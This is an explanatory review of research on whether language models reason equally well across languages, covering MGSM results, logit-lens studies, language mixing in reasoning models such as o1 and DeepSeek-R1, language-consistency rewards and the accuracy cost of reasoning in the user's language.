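# Do language models reason equally well in every language, and in which language should they think?

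## How English came to be the language models reason best in, 2022 to 2024

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text from a very large collection of it. For most models, most of that text is English, but people ask them questions in many other languages. Does skill at reasoning, such as solving arithmetic word problems, carry over from the language in which a model mostly learned it to other languages? And when a model writes out its working before it answers, which language should it use?

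Models read and write in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and companies usually charge by the token. A model's chain of thought, or reasoning trace, is the working it writes before its final answer. A low-resource language, such as Swahili or Telugu, has little text available for training. A pivot language, usually English, is one that a model works in to answer questions asked in another language.

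The question, the reasoning and the answer can each be in a different language. For example, a model may take a question in German, reason in English and reply in German. Reasoning in the language of the question is called native-language reasoning. Later models also mix languages within a single chain of thought. The early experiments mostly kept the question fixed and changed the language of the reasoning.

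### School mathematics in eleven languages

Much of the early evidence comes from one test, Multilingual Grade School Math (MGSM), which Shi, Suzgun and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners*. They had professional translators put 250 English word problems from GSM8K, an existing set of school mathematics questions, into Bengali, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Russian, Spanish, Swahili, Telugu and Thai. Each problem takes two to eight steps to solve. Because the problems are the same in all eleven languages and every answer is a number, a gap in scores ought to come from the language alone.

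They tested two of the largest models of the day, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM-540B, in four ways. Each prompt gave up to six solved examples before the question, and the models replied in the same form as the examples. In three of these ways, the examples showed either just the answer, step-by-step working in the question's own language, or step-by-step working in English. In the fourth, Google Translate put the question into English and the model worked entirely in English. The table gives the percentage of problems solved; the averages include English.

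| Method | GPT-3, average | GPT-3, Telugu | PaLM, average | PaLM, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 11.7 | 0.8 | 18.6 | 15.6 |
| Working in the question's language | 26.4 | 0.4 | 48.1 | 35.2 |
| Working in English | 31.6 | 5.6 | 51.3 | 44.4 |
| Question translated to English first | 45.6 | 42.8 | 55.0 | 51.2 |

Writing out its working helped PaLM far more than the choice of language did. Working in English rather than the problem's own language then raised its average by about three points, though it gained nine points in Swahili and lost about three in Thai. A three-point difference on 250 problems is about eight problems, which could easily be chance in a single language. The advantage of English shows more reliably in the averages, and in GPT-3, the weaker model.

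On whether skill carries over, the two models gave different answers. English made up 78% of PaLM's training text and Bengali 0.006%, yet PaLM solved 46.0% of the problems with Bengali working, almost the same as the 46.4% it managed in French. It can hardly have learned to solve word problems from so little Bengali. GPT-3 solved one Telugu problem in 250 with Telugu working, and 42.8% of the same problems once Google had translated them. It had the arithmetic and lacked the Telugu. Smaller open models, those whose weights anyone can download, looked more like GPT-3 for some time afterwards: *mCoT* (2024) lists Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model at 45.6% in English and 2.8% in Telugu. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size.)

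PaLM averaged 51.3% when the example questions in the prompt were in the language of the test and their solutions were in English. When the example questions were in English too, its average fell to 34.7%. So English helped only as the language of the reasoning.

### Letting the model translate for itself

Translating first gave the best averages, but Google Translate had learned from large collections of paired translations that neither model had seen, so the gain might have come entirely from that outside knowledge. In *Do Multilingual Language Models Think Better in English?*, Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues (2023) removed this advantage by prompting a model to translate the question into English, then giving the translation back to the same model to solve. They called this method self-translate and tested it on four sizes of XGLM, which was built for many languages, and three of LLaMA,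 which was trained mainly on English.

Averaged over five tasks, self-translation beat the direct approach for all seven models, raising the largest LLaMA's score from 43.1% to 46.6%. Self-translation adds no information from outside the model, so the model must already have had an ability that it didn't fully use when prompted in a language other than English. LLaMA was also worse than XGLM on some of the other multilingual tasks but much better on MGSM, which suggests that it applied arithmetic learned in English to questions in other languages. Etxaniz and colleagues concluded that skills transfer between languages, but not fully.

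The improvement in mathematics was smaller than the headline result suggests. On MGSM the largest LLaMA rose only from 15.5% to 16.3%, and every XGLM model solved less than 2% of the problems. Most of the improvement came from tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The paper also acknowledges a flaw in its materials, which is that human translators made all five datasets. Questions first written in English may be unusually easy to translate back into English, so questions written in Swahili by Swahili speakers would be a fairer test.

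### A test that no longer separates the best models

MGSM is now too easy to show much difference between languages in the best models. When Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, first ran it on the leading models of late 2025, GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English but only 80.0% in French, despite the large amount of French training text. Errors in the test caused most of this apparent gap. Some translations had changed the problem: in one, "every second glass" at a reduced price had become "each additional glass" in German. The marking code was also written for English number formats, so it incorrectly parsed the French 2.000, which means two thousand. With number formats handled properly and the questions corrected, GPT-5 scored 99.6% in English and 98.4% in French, and GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all reached at least 98% in every language. The revised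 set changes 15.8% of the questions on average, according to *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026).

Faulty questions therefore account for some of the gap between English and other languages in the older results. The comparison between reasoning in the question's own language and reasoning in English is more reliable, because both used the same faulty questions.

The gap persists in smaller models. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) revisited the idea with 100 problem templates in 15 languages. A program can fill each template with new names and numbers, so memorised answers are of little use. They tested open models and estimated that one with 32 billion parameters performs about as well on questions in Marathi as one with 10 billion does on the same questions in English. Larger size and written reasoning both narrowed the gap between high-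 and low-resource languages.

They also checked how far into a solution the models got. A language's share of web text, which they used as a stand-in for training data, made a difference to whether the right numbers from the question appeared in the working. It mattered more for the intermediate results and most for the final answer. Failure to understand the question is therefore only part of the problem. However, some of the loss at the last step is due to formatting. The models put their answer in the requested box 94.5% of the time in German but 77.1% in Marathi, and the marking program counted any answer it could not find as wrong.

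### Reading the middle layers

We can tell from scores that English helps, but not why. One popular explanation was that models translate everything into English internally, reason in English, and translate back. Checking this requires reading a model's computation before it finishes. The usual tool is the logit lens, which nostalgebraist (2020) introduced in *interpreting GPT*.

A model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector without changing how many numbers it contains. After the last layer, the model compares the resulting vector, *h*, with a stored vector, *u*, for every token in its vocabulary. The better the match, the more likely that token is to come next, with a probability proportional to exp(*u* · *h*). The logit lens does this last step early. It takes *h* from, say, layer 50 of 80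 and scores it as though it had come out of layer 80. Because the layers only add to the vector, the result is often a readable prediction of the next word.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the lens to Meta's Llama-2, whose training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. In one task, the prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as *fleur*, for the model to translate. They chose Chinese words and English equivalents that were each a single token, so they could track each version's probability from layer to layer.

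In the largest model, which has 80 layers, the lens gave neither the English nor the Chinese word a noticeable probability in the first 40. From about layer 41 to layer 70, it showed the English word "flower" as more likely, although neither the prompt nor the answer contained any English. In the last ten layers, the Chinese word became more likely. German, French and Russian showed the same pattern. But when the task was only to repeat a Chinese word, the probability of the Chinese word rose at the same time as that of the English word, or earlier.

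Wendler and colleagues thought the middle layers work with concepts that belong to no language, even though this pattern looks like silent translation. They based this on a second measurement, of how much of each vector points in directions that affect the word scores. They took the average squared cosine between the vector and the vocabulary's stored vectors, and divided it by the same average among the stored vectors themselves. The square root of this measure was only about 20% in the middle layers and rose to about 30% in the last ten layers, as the Chinese word took over. The lens therefore misses most of what a middle layer holds. In their view, the concepts lie closer to the English words for them than to the Chinese ones because English dominated training, and the lens shows the English words because it can show only words and those are the nearest.

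The lens also fails to give plausible predictions on some models, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. They proposed a version with an extra trained step. Wendler and colleagues chose not to use that version because it learns to match the model's final output, which would have removed any sign of the model passing through English.

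### English, or concepts that lie near English

The two readings are hard to separate with the lens alone. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) makes the best case for English, using whole sentences instead of single words in four open models. When the models wrote Dutch, French, German or Mandarin, nouns and verbs often appeared first in English in the middle layers. In two of the models, Aya-23-35B and Llama-3.1-70B, small grammatical words seldom did. For Mandarin, 71% of words passed through English in Gemma-2-27b, the least multilingual of the four, compared with 41% in Aya-23-35B, which was trained on 23 languages.

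They also altered the model's internal activations, which gives stronger evidence than only observing them. Subtracting the vector for "hate" from the vector for "love" gives a direction, and adding that direction while the model writes pushes the text towards love. Directions computed from English text steered French or German output better than directions computed from French or German text. If the model's internal space were neutral between languages, the source language should have made little difference.

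This result counts against neutrality. It fits a concept space tilted towards English just as well, and other results in the same paper support the tilt. Directions computed for one topic in different languages were fairly similar. When Schut and colleagues blended the English and Dutch vectors for "the capital of Canada", the answer generally stayed right and only its language changed.

Later work has mostly looked for features, patterns of internal activity that correspond to one recognisable idea. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) reports features for number, gender and tense that serve many languages at once in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. Switching off only the shared features reduced scores on a test of grammatical knowledge to nearly chance level across languages. For *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic asked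 its model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in several languages. Each time, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness became active and triggered a feature for largeness, and the model then expressed that idea in the language of the question. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model did. The prompts were very short, and Anthropic says that its method captures only a fraction of the computation even on those.

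The most direct test of whether models translate into English internally is to remove English from their training text. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) describes models trained on different proportions of English and other languages. Shared internal representations formed even in models with no English or no dominant language, which simple translation into English could not produce. The evidence so far favours the view that models use concepts shared across languages. They still tilt towards English, which appears to be largely a result of what developers put in the training text.

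### Answers that come before the working is finished

Finding an opposite or naming a capital city takes a step or two. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied longer problems and reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. They mainly tested three models, of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. They made each model reason in the language of the question, cut off its chain of thought at various points, and had it answer immediately.

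On MGSM, the 32-billion-parameter model got roughly a fifth of the problems right in English, French and Chinese with no written working. To summarise the curve, Liu and colleagues multiplied the accuracy at each cut by the share of right answers that had not yet appeared in the visible text, then averaged over all the cuts. A high score means the model often has the answer before writing it down. The model scored 0.53 in English, 0.51 in German and 0.30 in both Swahili and Telugu.

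Memorization accounts for some of this. MGSM has been public since 2022, so the models may have memorized its answers. To test this, researchers took the problems each model had solved without writing out any steps and changed one number in each. In English, the 32-billion-parameter model still gave the old answer at least once in ten tries for 32% of the changed problems. The true figure is somewhat lower, because about a tenth of the changes left the old answer correct. Rewording the problems without changing their content left most of the answers right, as one would expect if the model was computing them.

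The internal measurements are consistent with a shared space biased towards English. Vectors for German, Russian and Chinese problems lay closer to their English counterparts than those for Japanese or Telugu did. The German vectors were almost as close when the model got the problem wrong, so the closeness does not come merely from reaching the same number. The logit lens also showed the right answer rising through the layers in much the same way in every language, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the answer was a numeral, written identically in all eleven languages.

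The early answers nearly disappeared on harder problems. On translated problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students, no model scored above 0.06 in any language. A model can do much of a school word problem before it writes anything, so the language of its working matters less. It has to work out the answer to a competition problem in writing, and the choice of language can then keep it from reaching the solution.

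## Reasoning models that switch languages: o1, DeepSeek-R1 and later studies

In January 2025, users noticed that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 sometimes worked on English questions partly in Chinese or Persian before answering in English. TechSpot gathered examples from Reddit and X, ranging from simple counting to complex problems. One user had exchanged more than five messages with the model, none containing Chinese. In the earlier experiments, researchers had chosen the reasoning language, but nobody had asked o1 to switch.

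AI companies buy expert-level reasoning examples from labelling firms, many of them in China, and Ted Xiao, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thought o1 had picked up Chinese from those examples. That doesn't explain why it also switched to Persian. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's AI Reasoning Model 'Thinks' In Chinese Sometimes*, other experts objected that o1 was just as likely to switch to Hindi or Thai, and suggested that it used whichever language was most efficient for the task. Tiezhen Wang, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face, gave a personal preference as a human parallel: doing mathematics in Chinese because each digit is a single syllable. Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta said that a model has no notion of separate languages: "It's all just text to it." Guzdial's view is compatible with both other explanations, because a model writes Chinese when training has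 made a Chinese token likely at that point, whatever the reason.

Luca Soldaini of the Allen Institute for AI pointed out that outsiders could not check any of this, because OpenAI disclosed so little about the model. Gizmodo asked OpenAI for an explanation and did not immediately get one. OpenAI also hid o1's raw chain of thought and showed users a summary written by a model, so a Chinese phrase on the screen was only indirect evidence of what o1 had written. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, published in September 2024, Willison quoted the company's reasons for hiding it, which included competitive advantage and a wish to monitor the reasoning. Monitoring it meant not training it to suit users' preferences. Those would include a preference for one language, so this policy may have left nothing to keep o1's reasoning in English.

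Companies still usually hid reasoning traces in August 2026, as Ronacher noted, but anyone can read the traces of models with open weights. Most of the evidence on language mixing therefore comes from open models, starting with DeepSeek-R1, which came out in the same month as the reports about o1.

### How training on right answers lets mixing grow

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning on questions in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program can verify. The model made 16 attempts at each question. Each attempt could earn one reward for a correct answer and another for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. The rewards did not depend on how the model reasoned. During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model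 also sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought.

The training method compares each attempt with the others at the same question. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes every token in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If a correct attempt contains two Chinese phrases, training reinforces them whether or not they helped. Language mixing will tend to grow if mixed attempts are right slightly more often than others, and this training has no tendency to reduce it if they are right equally often.

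DeepSeek suspects that the mixing began with the base model, whose training text was mostly Chinese and English. R1-Zero was never trained to imitate worked examples written by people, so mixing can arise without the labellers in Xiao's explanation, though they may still have contributed to it in o1.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, tracked language mixing while training a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The share of its answers to English mathematics problems that mixed languages rose from 25% at the start to 100% after 1,800 steps. At the first four checkpoints, mixed answers earned more reward on average than unmixed ones, which would lead training to favour them. At step 1,200 the unmixed answers earned more, 0.611 against 0.555, yet mixing kept increasing. The percentages are consistent with samples of 64 answers. If that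 was the sample size, only nine answers at step 1,200 were unmixed, so the reversal may be due to chance.

### The language consistency reward

DeepSeek wanted its second model, R1, to be easier to read. It had another model translate the reasoning in some of R1's training examples into the language of the question, and it later filtered out examples with mixed languages. It also added a language consistency reward during reinforcement learning:

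language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the chain of thought

DeepSeek added this number directly to the other rewards. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a question, and in the attempts that mix languages, 70% of the words are in the target language. All four use the right markers, so the format reward doesn't affect the comparison.

| Attempt | Accuracy reward | Language reward | Total | Advantage | Advantage with accuracy alone |
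|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, one language | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +1.25 | +1 |
| Correct, mixed | 1 | 0.7 | 1.7 | +0.67 | +1 |
| Wrong, one language | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.67 | −1 |
| Wrong, mixed | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | −1.25 | −1 |

The average total is 1.35 and the standard deviation is about 0.52. Training still reinforces the correct mixed-language attempt, but only about half as strongly as the correct single-language one. Accuracy matters more than language here, since the wrong single-language attempt has a negative advantage.

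That changes when all four attempts are correct. With accuracy alone, every attempt would have an advantage of zero and the model would learn nothing from the question. With the language reward, if two attempts are pure and two are mixed, the pure ones have an advantage of +1 and the mixed ones −1. The same happens when all four are wrong. On questions that are much too easy or much too hard, the model therefore learns only to keep its language consistent, and it can earn more reward without reasoning any better.

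The supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, reports that DeepSeek tested this reward on a distilled model with 7 billion parameters (a small model trained on a larger one's output). Without the reward, the model's language became steadily less consistent. With it, consistency held steady, mathematics scores were comparable and coding scores were slightly worse. People often cite this test as showing that consistency makes models reason worse, and Li and colleagues write that discouraging language mixing in DeepSeek-R1 reduced its accuracy. But the test is weak evidence of a general loss, and it doesn't measure the loss in R1 itself.

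The loss of accuracy can be larger when the model is weak in the target language. In *Think Natively* (2025), removing a similar reward from the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model raised its accuracy, but every response then came out in English.

R1 still mixed languages. DeepSeek lists this as a limitation, warning that R1 may reason and even reply in English when the question is in neither English nor Chinese. Li and colleagues found that R1 mixed languages in more of its answers than R1-Zero did, although DeepSeek's account suggests the opposite. On 500 mathematics problems in Chinese, 27.1% of R1's answers contained a switch, compared with 10.9% of R1-Zero's. Li and colleagues suggest that the discrepancy may be due to their having the models always choose the most likely next token.

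Which model is more consistent also depends on the measure. R1 switched languages more often than R1-Zero but for shorter stretches, and it wrote only 0.38% of its tokens in the other language, compared with 0.82% for R1-Zero. By this second measure, the share of tokens, which is close to DeepSeek's reward, R1 was the more consistent of the two.

### When models mix

In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) studied R1, its distilled versions and several other models. They identified the language of each line of reasoning and calculated the entropy of the languages used, which is zero when all lines are in the same language and rises as the lines are spread more evenly across several. The models mostly reasoned in the language of the question when it was English or Chinese. They mixed languages much more on questions in Arabic, French, Hindi and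 Japanese, though their final answers usually stayed in the language of the question. One distilled model mixed Arabic, English, Persian and Chinese when reasoning about Arabic questions, similar to the language switching reported in o1.

Language mixing increased on harder problems. In the 70-billion-parameter distilled model, average entropy was 0.11 for elementary mathematics, 0.32 for high school and 0.39 for college. It was also higher in science and mathematics than in other subjects. Some of that may be measurement error, since a program can easily misidentify the language of a short line full of symbols.

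Li and colleagues studied language switches in QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba. On the 500 Chinese mathematics problems, 77.4% of its answers contained at least one switch, and there were about seven switches per problem on average. Only about 4% of the tokens were not in Chinese, because most switches lasted for a word or a phrase. Some switches weakly support the efficiency explanation. For example, the English word "undefined" is one token, while each of two Chinese equivalents takes two and is more ambiguous. Other switches were technical terms or stock phrases such as "Final Answer". Sometimes the model changed language entirely after getting stuck, but it often still failed to solve the problem.

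*Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (Lin and Jurgens, 2026) analysed 80,532 responses in seven languages, including Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba, from three models and 120 fine-tuned versions of them. Its statistical model allowed for differences between models, languages and questions. The odds of a right answer were about 1.5 times as high when the reasoning was mostly in English as when it was mostly in the language of the question. Responses that mixed languages were more often correct when the switched words had the right meaning, and slightly less often correct when the switches were very frequent. In a smaller set of 7,000 responses from 15 models, frequent switching made no significant difference.

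These findings are correlations. Harder questions lead to both more mixing and more wrong answers, so a simple comparison could make mixing look harmful when it isn't. A model that understands a question well is likely both to choose the right words when it switches and to answer correctly, so accurate switching may be a sign of understanding and have no effect of its own on the answer.

### Blocking the switches

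To test whether language mixing affects a model's answer, researchers have to change the mixing while keeping the question the same. Wang and colleagues did this by masking tokens in the wrong script so that the model could not choose them at any step of its reasoning. They tested three distilled versions of R1 on puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the model must work out who is which. The table gives the percentage of Hindi puzzles that each model solved.

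| Parameters | No restriction | Hindi script only | Latin script only | Latin and Chinese scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 33 | 3 | 71 | 66 |
| 32 billion | 39 | 5 | 60 | 58 |
| 14 billion | 32 | 6 | 46 | 48 |

Restricting the reasoning to Latin script, in practice mostly English, raised the scores by 44% to 115% in relative terms, or 14 to 38 percentage points, in models that did badly without the restriction. The 70-billion-parameter model failed to finish its reasoning on about a quarter of the Hindi puzzles, so part of its gain may come from finishing more often. The full DeepSeek-R1 solved at least 88% of the Hindi puzzles at every level of difficulty without any restriction.

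The experiment is good evidence that these models should not reason in Hindi, but it provides little evidence that mixing languages helps. Allowing Chinese as well as Latin script brought no consistent improvement over Latin alone. There was one large exception in Arabic, where the 32-billion-parameter model solved 81% of the puzzles when it could use Arabic and Chinese scripts, against 49% with Latin only. The other two models showed no gain as large. Wang and colleagues also used the logit lens and found that Latin script dominated the middle layers during Hindi puzzles, which is consistent with the earlier evidence of a bias towards English.

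Li and colleagues tested language mixing more directly with QwQ-32B-Preview, a model strong in both Chinese and English. When they barred it from using English on MATH500, a set of 500 Chinese mathematics problems, its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points, a drop that chance would rarely produce. But on 118 questions from the Gaokao, the Chinese university entrance examination, the model did better when it had to stay in Chinese.

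The reason may be that switching to English helps when English is the model's stronger language for that kind of problem and hurts when it is not. The model did slightly better on MATH500 in English (92.6%) than in Chinese (90.6%), and slightly better on the Gaokao questions in Chinese (87.7%) than in English (84.3%). This explanation is tentative because the differences are only ten problems on MATH500 and four on the Gaokao questions.

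Masking itself may also harm the model's reasoning. When the model is about to write "undefined" and the mask forbids it, the model must continue with a less probable Chinese token, which may lead to errors in the rest of the sentence. A lower score could then come from the interruption rather than the loss of English, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

The puzzle experiments partially check whether masking itself lowers accuracy. Averaged over the three distilled models, accuracy on English puzzles went from 83% to 82% when the reasoning had to stay in Latin script, and on Chinese puzzles from 66% to 65% when it had to stay in Chinese characters. Masking therefore has almost no effect on accuracy when a model would rarely have left the script anyway. It could have a larger effect on QwQ-32B-Preview, which the mask interrupts several times per problem. A better control would forbid equally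 likely Chinese words equally often, but neither paper reports one.

### Choosing and teaching better switches

If some switches help and others hurt, a model might do better by making only the good ones. Li and colleagues first measured the effect of individual switches by blocking or forcing one at a single point and letting the model finish. They tested about 12,000 such points in MATH500 answers. At about 80% of them, switching made no difference to whether the final answer was right. It turned a wrong answer into a right one at 10.5% and a right answer into a wrong one at 9.2%. Changing any word in a long chain of thought can alter the answer, so chance alone might produce a split this even.

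They then trained a probe, a small network that uses the model's internal activations at a possible switch to predict whether switching would help. Using the probe to block or force switches raised accuracy by 1.62 percentage points on MATH500 and 2.92 on the Gaokao questions, averaged over five random divisions of the problems. Each Gaokao test set held only about 24 questions, so the larger gain amounts to less than one extra correct answer per test. The gains are encouraging, but the experiment is too small to show that the probe reliably picks useful switches.

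Lin and Jurgens tried to change switching through further training instead. They compared six kinds of training data, including English reasoning, native-language reasoning and reasoning that mixed languages. None of the reasoning examples changed the models' switching much. Training them to translate sentences into English, with no reasoning, made their switches more accurate and less frequent. It also raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points in Amharic, Igbo, Swahili and Yoruba (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 3.11).

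Translation practice could have helped simply by improving the models' understanding of the questions. Lin and Jurgens used a statistical method called mediation analysis to separate this effect from that of better language switching, and attributed part of the gain to switching. The method can mislead when something unmeasured, such as how well the model understood the question, affects both the switching and the answer. Their experiment is good evidence that translation training helps in these languages, but weaker evidence that it works by changing how the models mix them.

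## What is lost when a model reasons in the user's language, 2025 and 2026

Someone who asks a question in French may want to follow the reasoning in French, but telling a model to reason in French often doesn't work. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six open reasoning models on questions in 11 languages and told them which language to think in. On problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the 32-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 used the requested language 46.3% of the time. It nearly always wrote English when told to think in French, and usually wrote Chinese when told to think in Japanese.

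Writing the start of the chain of thought for the model worked much better. Qi and colleagues began the reasoning with a sentence such as "By request, I will start thinking in French", translated into French, and the model continued from there. The table gives average percentages for the two largest models. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model and test | Used the language: instruction only | Used the language: with opening phrase | Accuracy: instruction only | Accuracy: with opening phrase |
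|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-32B, AIME | 46.3 | 97.9 | 25.5 | 17.0 |
| R1-Distill-32B, GPQA | 42.3 | 96.6 | 40.3 | 33.4 |
| R1-Distill-32B, MGSM | 94.0 | 98.8 | 70.2 | 71.7 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B, AIME | 32.9 | 95.8 | 44.8 | 29.6 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B, GPQA | 32.8 | 94.7 | 53.6 | 39.8 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B, MGSM | 83.1 | 98.6 | 75.4 | 71.9 |

On AIME, both models lost about a third of their score. On MGSM, the school mathematics test, R1-Distill-32B gained slightly, but it was already using the requested language 94% of the time, so the phrase could do little to change its language. The other five models all lost accuracy.

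These figures only approximate what is lost when a model reasons in the user's language. The AIME averages appear to cover every pairing of question and reasoning language, such as Bengali questions with German reasoning. The models had also received little training in long reasoning in most of these languages. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on as few as 100 examples in a language, it used that language more reliably, but its accuracy still fell.

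### Understanding the question and reasoning in the language

A wrong answer to a Swahili question could mean that the model misunderstood the Swahili, or that it understood and then reasoned badly in Swahili. Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025), in *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, separated the two by running the same problems in three ways: entirely in English, with the question in another language and the reasoning in English, and entirely in the other language. The total loss is then a sum of two parts:

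total loss = (all English − English reasoning only) + (English reasoning only − all in the other language)

The loss has two parts, one from comprehension and one from reasoning. Qwen3-8B-Base, an open multilingual model from Alibaba, was fine-tuned on 20,000 English chains of thought. It scored 94.6% on MATH-500 in the original English. On the Swahili version, it scored 71.4% when it reasoned in English, a comprehension loss of 23.2 points. When it also reasoned in Swahili, it scored 21.2%, a further loss of 50.2 points.

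| Language | English reasoning (%) | Native-language reasoning (%) | Points lost to comprehension | Points lost to reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 94.4 | 89.2 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| Thai | 91.6 | 77.4 | 3.0 | 14.2 |
| Japanese | 93.2 | 77.6 | 1.4 | 15.6 |
| Marathi | 89.8 | 45.6 | 4.8 | 44.2 |
| Swahili | 71.4 | 21.2 | 23.2 | 50.2 |
| Telugu | 90.2 | 30.0 | 4.4 | 60.2 |

Telugu is the most striking case. The model understood Telugu questions nearly as well as Thai ones, but it solved fewer than a third of the Telugu questions when it had to reason in that language.

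The split between comprehension and reasoning is approximate. The comprehension column includes any mistakes Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash made in translating the problems, and the reasoning column includes answers where the model got stuck repeating itself. The model had also been trained on long reasoning only in English, so the last column shows the loss before any such training in the user's language.

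Making the model larger mostly improved its understanding of questions in other languages, rather than its reasoning in those languages. Barua and colleagues tested the distilled R1 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on AIME. When the larger models reasoned in English, their scores on questions in Japanese, Afrikaans, Thai and Latvian came within about 10% of their scores on English questions, but their scores in Marathi, Telugu and Swahili stayed well below that. When the models reasoned in the language of the question, the 32-billion-parameter model did no better in any of the nine languages than the 7-billion-parameter model did in English, and it stayed near zero in Marathi, Telugu and Swahili.

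The pretraining text, which a model learns from before any fine-tuning, made a bigger difference. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on over a trillion extra tokens of mathematical text in English and Chinese. After identical fine-tuning, the mathematical version was about one point better on average when reasoning in English about questions in other languages. But it scored only 21.2% when reasoning in French, against 67.2% for the ordinary version. It also scored much lower when reasoning in Chinese, 39.8% against 76.2%, even though the extra text included Chinese.

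Of two Qwen models, the one pretrained on more languages lost less when it reasoned in languages other than English. Qwen3-8B-Base, pretrained on 119 languages and dialects, averaged 65.6% of its English score when reasoning in the other nine languages. Qwen2.5-7B, pretrained on 29 languages, averaged 35.8%. The models also differ in other ways, so the number of languages may not explain the whole gap.

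A small amount of training on reasoning in the target language also raised scores substantially in some languages. Barua and colleagues translated 1,000 English chains of thought into each language and fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-8B-Base on each translation. When reasoning in Telugu, the copy trained on Telugu translations scored 15.3% on AIME, compared with 3.3% for the copy trained on 20,000 English examples. In French, the score fell by two points. Translated examples generally worked better than examples that DeepSeek-R1 had written directly in the language, by 24.2 points on average in Chinese, although Marathi was an exception. The English-trained copy still did much better on the same Telugu questions when it reasoned in English, scoring 34.0%.

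The kinds of error also changed. Barua and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Pro sort the wrong AIME answers of a 70-billion-parameter distilled model. When the model reasoned in English, 47.6% of its errors were faulty reasoning steps and 0.7% were failures to produce proper output, such as endless repetition. When it reasoned in the native language, the shares were 34.4% and 11.3%. The second pair are shares of a larger number of errors, so the drop from 47.6% to 34.4% doesn't mean the model made fewer reasoning mistakes. In Telugu, misapplied concepts doubled from 14% to 28% of errors.

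### How far training closes the gap

Longer training brings native-language reasoning much closer to reasoning in English. In *GRPO Beyond English* (August 2026), Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues trained nine models of up to 8 billion parameters on computer-generated puzzles in 11 languages. They used GRPO, the reinforcement learning method used for DeepSeek-R1, and rewarded English reasoning in some runs and native-language reasoning in others. A model earned the language reward only if its answer was correct, whereas DeepSeek's scheme can reward language consistency even when the answer is wrong.

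Reasoning in English still scored higher, but only by 1.3 to 4.1 points on average, depending on the model. The difference was larger in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than in French, German, Chinese or Japanese.

These averages may understate what is lost. Dobler and colleagues rewarded native-language reasoning only where a model already used the language in at least 2.5% of its traces, which left out many of the hardest cases. The averages also include difficult mathematics on which some of the small models solved almost nothing, so neither reasoning language could score much higher than the other. Some individual results were bad. For example, training on Swahili puzzles with a reward for Swahili reasoning made the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 worse at easy mathematics, whereas a reward for English reasoning made it better. Dobler and colleagues ran each combination only once, so some of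 these reversals could be chance.

The 2.5% condition reflects a limit of reinforcement learning, which can only strengthen what a model already does occasionally. In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, Jinnai (2026) rewarded Qwen-3-8B for reasoning in Japanese, but after 15,000 training steps only 6 of 192 reasoning traces contained any Japanese. A version of the same model with extra pretraining on Japanese text switched completely to Japanese reasoning within a few hundred steps, even when the question was in English.

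This Japanese-reasoning model at best matched the models that reasoned in English, and it did worse on the Japanese versions of science and mathematics tests. The comparison may even have favoured it, because Jinnai limited every model to 4,096 new tokens per answer and only this one had learned to keep within that limit. On one biology question that both answered correctly, it wrote 1,646 characters of reasoning and Qwen-3-8B wrote 11,963.

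Reasoning in Japanese didn't help the model with questions about Japanese life. On a test of everyday moral judgments in Japan, it scored 86.7%, against 88.3% for the model it was built from, and on a test of cultural bias it scored 85.8% against 97.9%. It also scored lower on moral questions translated from English, so Jinnai suspects that training mostly on mathematics and code weakened its social judgment in general.

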